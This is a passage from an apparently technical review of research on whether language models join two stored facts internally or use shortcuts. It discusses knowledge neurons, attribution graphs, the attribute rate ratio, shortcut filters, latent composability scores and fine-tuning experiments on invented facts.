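| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 → 25.4 | 29.2 → 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 → 17.5 | 13.7 → 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 → 22.1 | 12.5 → 14.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEND | 31.1 → 21.5 | 25.0 → 23.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, ROME | 32.1 → 25.4 | 17.7 → 19.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEMIT | 29.3 → 22.1 | 17.5 → 20.1 |

Old answers became less common in all six cases, but correct new answers increased in only five, and never by more than 2.7 points. In the sixth, LLaMA 2 with MEND, old answers fell by almost ten points and correct ones fell too. Removing the shortcut often moved the model from the old answer to another wrong one, which suggests that the shortcut was not the only thing keeping the two-hop route from producing the new answer.

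The drop in old answers is also less specific to shortcuts than it looks. The researchers chose these neurons for supporting the old answer, so erasing them should weaken that answer however the model reached it. A useful comparison would have been to erase equally influential neurons that belong to the one-hop questions, but the main results do not include this.

### Correct answers without both facts

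*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the same kind of neuron to check each correct two-hop answer for signs that the model recalled the two single facts. It measures how active a fact's neurons are when the model answers the one-hop question about that fact. If their activity is far below that level during the two-hop question, the fact counts as not recalled. The study treats an answer as a shortcut if the model recalled only one of the facts or neither.

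This catches something that checking only the answer would miss, but it assumes that a model uses the same neurons for a fact in both kinds of question. The editing experiments give a reason to doubt this for the second fact, because the model may have to look it up in higher layers when it comes after another hop. If so, a correct answer with only the first fact "recalled" could be an ordinary two-hop answer that used a different copy of the second fact.

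Yao and colleagues (2024) studied knowledge circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a fact. They report that some two-hop answers stay correct after the first fact is removed. These answers don't need the first hop, but the model may still use the first fact when it is available.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture of both routes in one answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or associated Dallas directly with Austin.

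The researchers built an attribution graph for this prompt and grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph, the Dallas features activate a group for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group both support "Austin". An arrow also runs from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning.

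An attribution graph describes a more readable substitute for the model, so the researchers tested its main predictions in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model then named the capitals of other states. These answers resemble a relation-object guess, because the question's wording still calls for a state capital but nothing identifies the state. Suppressing "say a capital" instead made the model continue with something other than a capital.

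In the most important test, the researchers replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot produce that answer, so the second hop must have used the inserted state. Similar replacements worked with places that were not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

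These tests establish the two-hop route much better than they measure the shortcut. Replacing Texas with California removes support for Austin and adds support for Sacramento, which may have outweighed the direct route. Suppression also pushes against the answer instead of only withdrawing support from it, because the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original value. It is therefore hard to say how much of the original support for "Austin" came directly from Dallas.

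The Dallas prompt is also a single, hand-picked example. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes. The result shows that both routes can operate together in one answer, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often they do.

### The attribute rate ratio

Building and checking a graph for every question would take far too long, so in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for a single number that separates two-hop answers from shortcuts. They took the words that a model associates with the head entity at the entity's last token, and compared them with words about the bridge and words about the answer.

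Take "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is". The bridge is Peru and the answer is Spanish. The calculation has four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "Machu Picchu" and keep the 1,000 highest-ranking tokens.
2. Collect Wikipedia paragraphs about Peru, and remove common words and word fragments.
3. Calculate the share of the 1,000 tokens that occur in those paragraphs. This is the attribute rate of the bridge, AR(b).
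4. Do the same for the answer to get AR(o), where o stands for "object", and compare the two rates.

The attribute rate ratio is

ARR(b, o) = log(AR(b) / AR(o))

A positive value means that the hidden state contains more vocabulary related to the bridge than to the answer, which the researchers take as a sign of two-hop reasoning. They treat zero or a negative value as a shortcut. They average the value over a few consecutive layers around the point where information starts to move from the head entity to the last position.

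Testing the ratio required questions that were labelled beforehand. Of the 4,728 two-hop questions that LLaMA 2 7B could answer, 1,878 went into the shortcut group, mostly because the model still gave the right answer when the head entity or one of the relations was masked. Another 328 went into the reasoning group because they passed the shortcut tests, the model could recall both single facts, and it named the expected bridge when it wrote out its steps. More than half of the questions fitted neither group.

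In the reasoning group, the average rates were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer, a natural log ratio of log(58/38) = 0.42. In the shortcut group, they were 5% and 35%, a log ratio of −1.95. The answer rate was almost the same in both groups, so nearly all the difference in the log ratio came from the bridge rate.

Across eight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the ratio correctly identified 89% to 92% of the shortcut questions and 86% to 89% of the reasoning questions. This is impressive for such a simple measure, but shortcuts are so much more common that even a small error rate mislabels many of them. In LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio would correctly label about 288 of the 328 reasoning questions, but it would also label about 182 shortcut questions as reasoning. Nearly four in ten of the answers it marks as two-hop reasoning would therefore be shortcuts by the researchers' own labels.

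Those labels come from behavior, so agreement with them does not establish the true route. The groups also contain different questions, with examples including Machu Picchu for reasoning and the Eiffel Tower for shortcuts, and a famous landmark may bring up different words for reasons unrelated to the route. Leaving out the questions that fit neither group probably makes the classification easier.

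Yang, Sun and colleagues tried two interventions that address part of this problem. In the first, they reduced the scores of bridge-related words in the hidden states of the reasoning group, while trying to preserve those of answer-related words. The right answer became less probable, so the bridge-related information had contributed somewhat to it. In the second, they fine-tuned the models on text that put head entities and answers together more often. In LLaMA 2 7B's reasoning group, the bridge's rate fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed, from 38% to 37%. The average ratio became negative. The questions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so their subject matter cannot explain the change. This is the best evidence that the ratio responds to shortcut learning.

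The researchers also placed a false supporting fact in the prompt, which resembles an edit but leaves the weights unchanged. For a question asking in which borough Callum McManaman was born, the prompt claimed that he was born in France. Among questions that LLaMA 2 7B still answered correctly despite such a claim, 77% had a negative ratio, compared with 54% of those it then got wrong. (The paper's discussion reverses the descriptions of these two groups, but its definitions and examples support this reading.) A false bridge should do less damage to an answer that does not depend on the bridge, so shortcuts can make a model resist both misleading information and corrections.

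### One answer, two routes

Sorting every answer into "shortcut" or "reasoning" assumes that a model takes one route at a time. The Dallas graph suggests that it often adds their contributions together. Suppose the route through Texas adds 4 to the score for "Austin", the direct route from Dallas adds 2, and the only rival answer has a score of 1. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Active routes | Score for "Austin" | Probability of "Austin" |
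|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 99% |
| Through Texas only | 4 | 95% |
| Direct only | 2 | 73% |
| Neither | 0 | 27% |

Blocking the direct route lowers performance by 4 percentage points, and blocking the route through Texas lowers it by 26. Blocking both lowers it by 72, far more than the two separate losses combined. A researcher who blocked only one route at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

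A masking test would make the opposite error. If it disabled the route through Texas, the model would still prefer "Austin", so the test would count the question as a shortcut case, even though the two-hop route supplied two-thirds of the score with the full question. Showing that the shortcut is sufficient is a good reason to exclude the question from a test of two-hop ability, but it doesn't show that the model made no use of the route through Texas.

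Whether an edit carries over to two-hop questions depends on the same balance. Suppose an editor teaches this model that Dallas is in California. The two-hop route may then add 4 to "Sacramento" while the direct route still adds 2 to "Austin", so the edit succeeds even though the shortcut is intact. If the new fact reaches the second hop only weakly and the two-hop route adds just 1.5, the model answers "Austin". The shortcut then seems to have caused the failure, although a stronger or earlier bridge would have overcome it.

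## Measuring two-hop ability with shortcuts removed

A correct answer is evidence of two-hop ability only if the model could not have reached it by a shortcut. Researchers use two filters to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. One filter, input ablation, deletes part of the question and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. The other searches training text for documents that mention both the head entity and the answer, from which a model could have learned to associate the two.

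### Deleting part of the question

For each model, Biran and colleagues applied input ablation to their 82,020 questions. They discarded a question if the model still answered correctly without the head entity, as in "The spouse of the performer is", or without the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

The filter removed about 10% of the questions for Pythia 12B and 14% for LLaMA 3 70B. Shortcuts probably account for a larger share of correct answers, because questions that the model cannot answer in any form always pass the filter.

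The filter can miss a shortcut because it checks only the answer the model gives. Biran and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "unknown" at 35% and "Yoko Ono" at 30%, so the question passes the filter. In the full question, the word "performer" may make "unknown" less likely without leading the model to Lennon, and "Yoko Ono" then comes first. The model would then be correct largely because it associates the song with Ono, which the filter did not detect. "The spouse of Imagine is" is also a strange sentence, and the model's completion may reflect that strangeness instead of what it associates with the song.

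The filter can also discard real two-hop answers. A model given "The spouse of Imagine is" may recognize a song title, interpret the prompt as being about the singer, and look up Lennon's spouse. It has then made both hops, supplying the relation that the prompt left out.

### Excluding pairs that appear together

For the second filter, researchers search a large collection of text for documents that contain both e1 and e3, and drop the question if they find one. This filter does not depend on how a model responds to an incomplete sentence. It would remove a question that pairs "Imagine" with "Yoko Ono", for example. If two names never appear in the same document, the model has no direct opportunity to learn that one goes with the other.

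Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES test set around this filter. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers used a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents and also checked with Google Search. They also removed questions that a model could guess from the popularity of the answer or from a partial match between names. This left 7,232 questions covering 17 relation types.

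One study found that 85.3% of an earlier two-hop dataset was exposed to subject-object shortcuts, which are direct associations between the head entity and the answer. A model had the opportunity to learn these associations but did not necessarily use them. Still, a score on such a dataset is weak evidence of how often the model joined two facts.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also say that Biran and colleagues overlooked subject-object shortcuts, which is too strong. Biran and colleagues used a prompt that drops the first relation but keeps the head entity, and they state that they included it to catch correct answers that come from a high correlation between e1 and e3. A fairer criticism is that they tested for this association only through the model's response to one shortened prompt, and never checked whether the names appeared together in training text, so they could have missed weak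 associations.

The two filters test different things, so neither can replace the other. Ablation tests whether a particular model can still answer when part of the question is removed. The document search tests whether the association appears in the training text at all, so its result does not depend on the model. A famous pair may appear together in thousands of documents without the model having learned the link, in which case the search discards a valid question. A model may also guess a common answer for a pair that no document contains, which only ablation or a similar check would detect.

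### Latent composability

Yang, Kassner and colleagues score each model by its *latent composability*:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly without written steps ÷ usable two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts

The measurement must exclude questions whose answers the model can guess. It must also exclude responses that mention the bridge entity before the final answer, because the model has then written down an intermediate step.

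Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions and knows both single facts for 700 of them. Removing 40 whose answers it can guess, and 10 others where it writes the name of the bridge before answering, leaves 650. If it answers 52 of these correctly, its latent composability is 52/650, or 8%. Keeping the 40 guessable questions would raise the score to 92/690, or 13%, even though the model would be no better at combining facts.

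Latent composability is close to the reverse of the compositionality gap. Both are measured only on questions whose single facts the model knows. The gap counts the questions the model gets wrong, while latent composability counts the ones it gets right, excluding correct answers that a shortcut could explain.

The researchers tested 41 models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had a latent composability of 7.6%, but it reached 92.8% when it wrote out its steps. The facts were clearly available to the model, and it could combine them once it had written out the bridge entity.

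Scores were about three times as high with the shortcuts left in, which is a large error for anyone measuring how well models reason internally. But shortcuts may not account for the whole difference. Pairs that share documents tend to be better known, and models recall well-known facts more reliably. A model can answer a one-hop question correctly and still know the fact too weakly to use it in a second hop. Removing pairs that appear together therefore also removes some two-hop questions that are easy because their facts are well known.

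The researchers also examined checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo, an open model. They conclude that latent two-hop reasoning emerges during pretraining, and 12 of 13 cases were consistent with this. Thirteen cases are enough to show that the ability can arise without special training, but too few to establish much about when it does.

### Years and countries

GPT-4o's overall latent composability was 7.6%, but it varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. It was 84.5% when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. The bridge is a year in, for example, the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain singer was born.

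The overall score is close to the score for years because nearly all of the questions have a year as their bridge:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of SOCRATES | GPT-4o's latent composability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 84.5% |
| Other | 91 | 1.3% | |

If every question counted toward the score, the model would answer about 398 year questions and about 140 country questions correctly. Country questions would then account for a quarter of the correct answers, though they make up only 2.3% of the test. The real counts are smaller because the score leaves out questions whose single facts the model doesn't know. The same model would score about 45% on a test with equal numbers of year and country questions.

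GPT-4o's 7.6% score comes from a test made almost entirely of questions about years, so it is not a useful summary of how often the model can combine two facts. The country score is limited by the small number of questions. Even if all 166 counted, the 95% margin of error would be about ±5.5 percentage points, and it would not cover the possibility that other questions about countries are harder.

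The mix of bridges also affects the comparison with unfiltered questions, where shortcuts remain. Given GPT-4o's scores for the two kinds of bridge, raising the share of country questions from 2% to 22% would triple the overall score even with no added shortcuts. The threefold difference therefore measures the effect of shortcuts only if the filtered and unfiltered questions have a similar mix of bridges.

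The document search may partly explain why years dominate. A person and the country that hosted the Olympics in their birth year are unlikely to appear in the same article. When the bridge is a country, the two ends are often related. For example, a city and its country's currency will appear together in many travel guides, so the search will discard that pair.

We can only speculate about why models do so much better with countries. Training text may often require a model to infer an unnamed country, as when an article mentions a city and then the president, but seldom an unnamed birth year. There are also fewer well-known countries than people, so it may be easier for a model to map many names to the same internal representation of "France" than to retrieve a precise year for each person. Or the model may represent the year in a form that works for completing "was born in" but not for looking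 up an event.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models formed a readable representation of the bridge more often for the kinds of question with higher latent composability. This suggests that part of the difficulty with years arises in the first hop. Late hopping may also contribute, because if models resolve years in higher layers than countries, they have fewer layers left for the second lookup. Researchers could check this by comparing the layers in which the two kinds of bridge first appear, using questions that the model answers correctly in their one-hop form.

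### What the filters miss

A model can learn an association between two entities from a text that does not use their names, and a document search for those names would miss that text. For example, an article might refer to "Lennon's best-known solo single" and "his second wife" without containing "Imagine" or "Yoko Ono". Adding alternative names to the search helps with cases such as "Republic of Korea" for South Korea, but no list covers every possible description.

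The proxy corpus also differs from a particular model's training data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, which may include licensed books, transcripts or text written by other models. A search engine extends the check beyond the corpus, but only to pages it has indexed. Finding no document that contains both names in either the corpus or the search results is good evidence that the pair is rare, but it doesn't prove that the model never saw the names together.

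Indirect associations are harder to exclude because they can form without any document that mentions both the subject and the answer. Suppose one article compares a singer with an athlete of the same age, and another describes the athlete's love of Seoul. Neither article mentions both the singer and South Korea, but training on both articles could lead the model to associate them. The model might then prefer "South Korea" for a question about the Olympics in the singer's birth year without ever representing 1988, the intermediate entity the question requires. The association runs through the athlete instead.

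These leaks would raise the score, so they matter more for high scores than for low ones. GPT-4o scored only 5.7% on year questions, and if any of those correct answers came from leaks, the model joins facts through a year even less often than the score suggests. Its 84.5% on country questions is more likely to be inflated. A language, a surname or part of a place name can suggest a country, and the model may then answer with one of the country's best-known attributes without having recalled the specific first fact.

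A stricter control is to teach a model invented facts that no earlier text could have connected, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does. But facts learned this way may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, so tests on real facts are still needed.

### Newer models answering without written steps

The SOCRATES scores describe models of 2024. Three tests from 2026 cover newer models, with weaker or different protection against shortcuts.

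In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt avoids shortcuts by joining facts from unrelated subjects. One question is about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium has nothing to do with literature, so a text that mentions it is unlikely to name the winner. Greenblatt also left out descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so common a description of Andrew Johnson that a model may recognize it as a single item, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

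Adding a third hop lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 34% and Opus 4's from 31% to 7%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The meaningless count added after each question also helped Gemini with the harder questions. Without it, Gemini's three-hop score was 18%.

The drop after three hops is steeper than independent errors would predict. If Gemini joined one fact to the next 60% of the time, it should make two joins in 36% of cases, which is close to its three-hop score. It should make the three joins needed for a four-hop question in about 22% of cases, but it did no better than chance or only slightly better. The comparison is rough because the four-hop questions use somewhat different facts, but it suggests that the model runs out of a resource it needs, perhaps usable layers, rather than just having one more chance to make a mistake.

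Missing knowledge explains very little here. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing.

A related experiment separates recalling two facts from using one fact to find another. Greenblatt first asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. The model can recall both in parallel because neither depends on the other. He then asked which element has an atomic number equal to such a sum, so the model had to do the addition before it could look up the answer.

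| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, question repeated five times | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, count from 1 to 300 added | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 nearly always named an element correctly from its atomic number, and it usually found the sum of two facts, but it almost never did one after the other without writing out its reasoning. The second set excluded atomic numbers from the facts to be added, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. This result shows the difficulty more cleanly than an ordinary two-hop score, because the addition task already requires recalling two facts and combining them.

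Scores still depend heavily on which facts are tested. On a two-hop subset with facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A ten-point difference between two models on one dataset could therefore disappear or reverse on another.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off. They built chains of up to six hops from random walks through Wikidata, using 30 relations that each have a single value, and kept 200 chains of each length. To remove shortcuts, they excluded a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbors in it, or if one entity's name contained the name of a later one. They also confirmed that the model knew each individual fact in the chain.

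They report detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When the models had to rely on memory, they answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the facts were in the prompt, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. For that test, the researchers gave each entity an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the models could neither remember the answer nor pick it out by its type.

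The perfect score with facts in the prompt shows that these models can follow a chain of two facts in a single pass. Late hopping is one possible explanation for the difference. Attention may be able to find a fact in the prompt from many different layers, while a stored fact is available only in some of them. Another possible explanation is that the model starts joining the facts before it reaches the question. When it reads that B's spouse is C, it can look back to the statement that B performed song A and represent C as the spouse of A's performer. The question would then require only one lookup.

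Despite the perfect score, models can evidently still fail with the facts in the prompt when they have to search through them. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked the same three models to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models succeeded in only 9% to 40% of cases, although they could name a direct neighbor in 99% to 100%. This task has more branches than a Wikidata chain, and the model must also check that no shorter path exists.

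The two-hop scores of 37% to 64% cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 7.6%, because the datasets exclude shortcuts differently and use different mixes of bridges. *ImplicitHop* excludes pairs that are directly linked in Wikidata, whereas SOCRATES applies a much stricter rule and excludes pairs that appear together in documents. A song and its performer's spouse, for example, may have no direct link in Wikidata and still appear together in thousands of documents. GPT-4o scored anywhere from 5.7% to 84.5% depending on the bridge, so a score of 50% could come from better reasoning or just from fewer questions whose bridge is a year.

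Greenblatt's results are somewhat better evidence of progress because he gave older and newer models the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 did better than GPT-4 even without the added count. Many of his bridges are numbers, including years, so models no longer almost always fail when the bridge is a number. How high current models would score on SOCRATES itself is unknown.

The evidence on OpenAI's recent models is less systematic. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test from September 2026, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. The author ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, told the models to give only the answer, and confirmed that OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens each time.

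Four of the prompts lead to the same answer through chains of increasing length. Each involves a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The four prompts differ in how they identify the capital.

| How the question identifies the capital | Runs per model | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
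| By name, as Belgrade | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Astra is clearly better than Sol at these questions, but shortcuts could explain some of its success. Few international airports are named after an inventor, so the model might guess the inventor without identifying the capital. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the description grew longer, which should not have happened if it had ignored the geography completely. Even the 20% may reflect guessing. Most surnames have four to nine letters, which leaves about six likely elements, and a random choice among those would be right about one time in six. Repeating the question 20 times measures how consistently Astra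 answers that question, not how well it does on questions of that length.

The author made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But a new question can still contain words that Astra already associates with the answer. Deleting the capital from the prompt, as Biran and colleagues deleted the song title, would show how often Astra can guess the inventor from the rest.

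The author's tentative explanation for the improvement is that Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends its hidden states through some of the same layers more than once. A bridge entity found late in the first loop could then reach the lower layers for another lookup. Looping would do automatically what back-patching does by hand, and it would pass on the whole hidden state instead of a single written token. According to the author, OpenAI attributes the gain to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping. Researchers could test the looping explanation directly on an open looped model by varying the number of loops and checking whether accuracy rises on two-hop questions that pass both filters while accuracy on the single facts stays the same.

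## Why knowing both facts is not enough

Filtering real questions can't fully exclude shortcuts, because nobody can check everything a model was trained on. Researchers avoid this by inventing the facts. For example, they might make up a man called Russ whose wife, Hay, was born in a fictional city called Showing. No earlier text connects Russ with Showing, so a model that learns the two facts from separate documents and then names the birthplace of Russ's wife must have combined them, unless it guessed.

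The example comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The researchers invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 triplets, the training text contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps, to show the models how to join the facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were the test. With 30 phrasings of each question, the training text came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

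The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. A model can make progress before it ranks the right answer first, so the researchers also measured test loss, which falls as the right answer becomes more probable, for the two open models. Throughout training, the loss was nearly the same for the right answers and for answers shuffled among the questions, so knowing about Russ and Hay did not make "Showing" noticeably more probable than another invented person's birthplace.

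Weak recall can't explain this failure, since the models could use the same facts in writing. Three other explanations are possible, and each predicts that a different change should help:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Layer order | The model finds Hay above the layers that could supply her birthplace | Teaching the second fact to higher layers |
| Format | The model represents Hay in a form fit for writing her name but not for looking her up | Making the inferred Hay resemble the written name |
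| Training pressure | Training gives the model too little reason to join facts | More practice on two-hop questions |

### Forcing the right layer order

If a model stores each fact in one randomly chosen layer, the first fact will be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. A model whose only problem was layer order should answer about half of the two-hop questions. The actual scores were far below 50%, which the researchers call a lower bound because a model may store a fact in several layers.

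However, fewer than 50% of random placements may work, because the model also needs some layers to carry the bridge from "Russ" to the last position. If the second fact had to be at least ten layers above the first, only 25% of random placements in a 32-layer model would work. Fine-tuning may also put most new facts into the same few layers, which would make a usable order even rarer. The chance-level scores alone therefore don't rule out late hopping.

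To test it more directly, the researchers controlled the order. They trained Llama 3 8B in three stages:

1. Layers 0 to 12 learned the first facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay", while the other layers stayed frozen.
2. Layers 12 to 24 learned the second facts, such as "Hay was born in Showing", with the other layers frozen.
3. All layers trained on the two-hop questions.

The researchers went through the stages twice to limit forgetting, and ran a comparison in which every layer could change at every stage. Forcing the right order reduced the test loss slightly, but the loss stayed close to chance level, and the model still could not answer the two-hop questions directly. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps. Accuracy on both stayed above zero, so weaker recall probably does not explain the whole failure.

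This is good evidence that layer order is not the only obstacle for newly taught facts. It is weaker evidence against late hopping, because the experiment controlled which weights changed but not when the bridge became available. Training layers 0 to 12 to produce "Hay" might leave a signal at "Russ" that becomes a usable representation of Hay only at layer 25, too late to look up a birthplace stored in layers 12 to 24. Decoding the bridge at every layer would help settle the question.

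The second stage may also fail because layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained her name. They learned to respond to the lower layers' output for a written "Hay", and the output for "Russ's spouse" may be different. In that case, the model could not retrieve the second fact even though it is stored in the right layers.

Layer order did matter when He, Chen and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J. Their questions combined a new fact with one from pretraining, so one of the two hops already worked. When both facts are new, another obstacle may stop the model before layer order matters. Together with the back-patching results on real questions, this suggests that late hopping is an obstacle but not the only one.

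### One new fact and one old one

In another experiment from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. It then had to name an attribute of that language, such as its creator (Martin Odersky), which it could know only from pretraining. The researchers made 17 such datasets, with about 20 new facts each, and asked 63 kinds of two-hop question. They gave the model no two-hop examples to learn from.

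The model recalled over 99% of the new first facts and about 65% of the old second facts. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps. If it could recall the second fact for every question it got right, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it could recall both (20/65).

The right answers also had a much lower loss than shuffled ones, so the model was not just naming common answers. The researchers' claim that no shortcut could produce such a result is slightly too strong. Some datasets concern countries of birth, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname, so a model might guess Finland from the name alone. But a surname gives no clue to a favorite programming language, and the model often answered those questions correctly too.

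This is some of the clearest evidence that a pretrained language model can join two facts it never saw together. The researchers were surprised that it worked, because a mixture of new and old facts should fail if fine-tuned facts are unsuitable for latent reasoning. But the experiment always used a new fact for the first hop and a fact from pretraining for the second, so new facts may work for the first hop but not the second. The results from GPT-J fit this idea, since new facts worked more often in the first hop of two-hop questions than in the second.

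### A name the model can write but not look up

One proposed explanation is that the model represents the bridge entity differently in the two facts. When a model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", training favors a hidden state that gives the token "Hay" a high score. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it starts from the hidden state that the written word "Hay" produces. Training does not require these two states to be similar. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as input.

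They tried to improve the bridge by adding a training objective at layer 10, at the end of the phrase describing it. One version required the logit lens to show "Hay" there. The other required the hidden state to point in the same direction as the vector for the written word "Hay", which comes close to directly testing the format explanation.

Neither version improved two-hop accuracy. But the model learned to meet the objective only for the training questions. Its bridge representations for the held-out questions remained poor, so the experiment can't show whether well-formed ones would have helped. The objective also didn't encourage the model to use the bridge in a second lookup.

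### What much longer training does

Fine-tuning on a few hundred triplets gives a model little practice. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already given a model far more, training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. They also used 95% of these facts in two-hop questions, some of which they held out for testing. The other 5% appeared in training only on their own.

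After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but had never scored above 9.2% on the new ones. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The model's hidden states suggest that it first memorized a direct link from each complete question to its answer. During the longer training, it developed a second lookup in layers 5 to 8 that used the bridge from the lower layers. Wang and colleagues think it switched because joining facts requires storing less. Memorizing all of the roughly 273,600 two-hop training questions as well as the single facts means storing about 313,600 items, whereas a model that makes two hops needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, a training penalty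 on large weights, favors the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay made the model switch sooner.

This explains why the proportion of two-hop questions mattered more than the total amount of data. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning the training set. Adding more entities at the same proportion did not speed up the change.

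By this standard, fine-tuning in the Russ and Hay experiment did almost nothing to favor joining facts over memorizing answers. The models learned 450 two-hop answers alongside 1,386 single facts, about one for every three. Memorizing those answers takes no more storage than a second copy of the 450 birthplaces involved. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* acknowledges that this proportion may have been too low, though it is unclear whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

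Longer training did not help with the 5% of facts that appeared in the training data only on their own. Accuracy on two-hop questions made from these facts was still zero after 2 million steps. An ordinary transformer can't reuse its lower layers for the second hop, so it needs another copy of each second fact in its higher layers. Nothing in training led the model to store that copy for a fact that no training question used as a second hop. The model did succeed with such facts when the task was to compare two entities, which does not require feeding the result of one lookup into another.

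### Only the second hop needs practice

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this setup but separated the two hops. It tested an eight-layer model on four kinds of new question, grouped by whether each of the two facts had appeared in any two-hop training question. In the test names, "I" means the fact had appeared in one and "O" means it had not.

| Test | First fact practiced in two-hop questions | Second fact practiced in two-hop questions | Accuracy after long training |
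|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Yes | Yes | About 100% |
| Test-OI | No | Yes | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | Yes | No | Near zero |
| Test-OO | No | No | Near zero |

The model knew each individual fact, so only its practice on two-hop questions explains the difference. It could still use Russ's marriage when that fact had not appeared in those practice questions, but it failed when Hay's birthplace had not appeared in them.

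This pattern helps explain the fine-tuning results. The 243 held-out triplets correspond to Test-OO because the models saw each fact in them only on its own. The question about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen resembles Test-OI if pretraining included texts that required facts about Scala without naming it. That is plausible for well-known entities but hard to verify.

To find out why the first fact needs no such practice, the researchers repeated the exchange of bridge states described earlier, which they call entity patching, at different points in training. States from practiced facts became interchangeable first, as accuracy on Test-II rose, and states from unpracticed facts followed as accuracy on Test-OI rose. The model seems to learn to represent Hay the same way whether it reaches her through "Russ's spouse" or another description, so that the second hop works with either.

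To explain the failures, the researchers examined what the upper layers do when the model recalls a single fact. They fitted one matrix W to predict the final hidden state from the state in a lower layer:

h(final) ≈ W h(layer 5)

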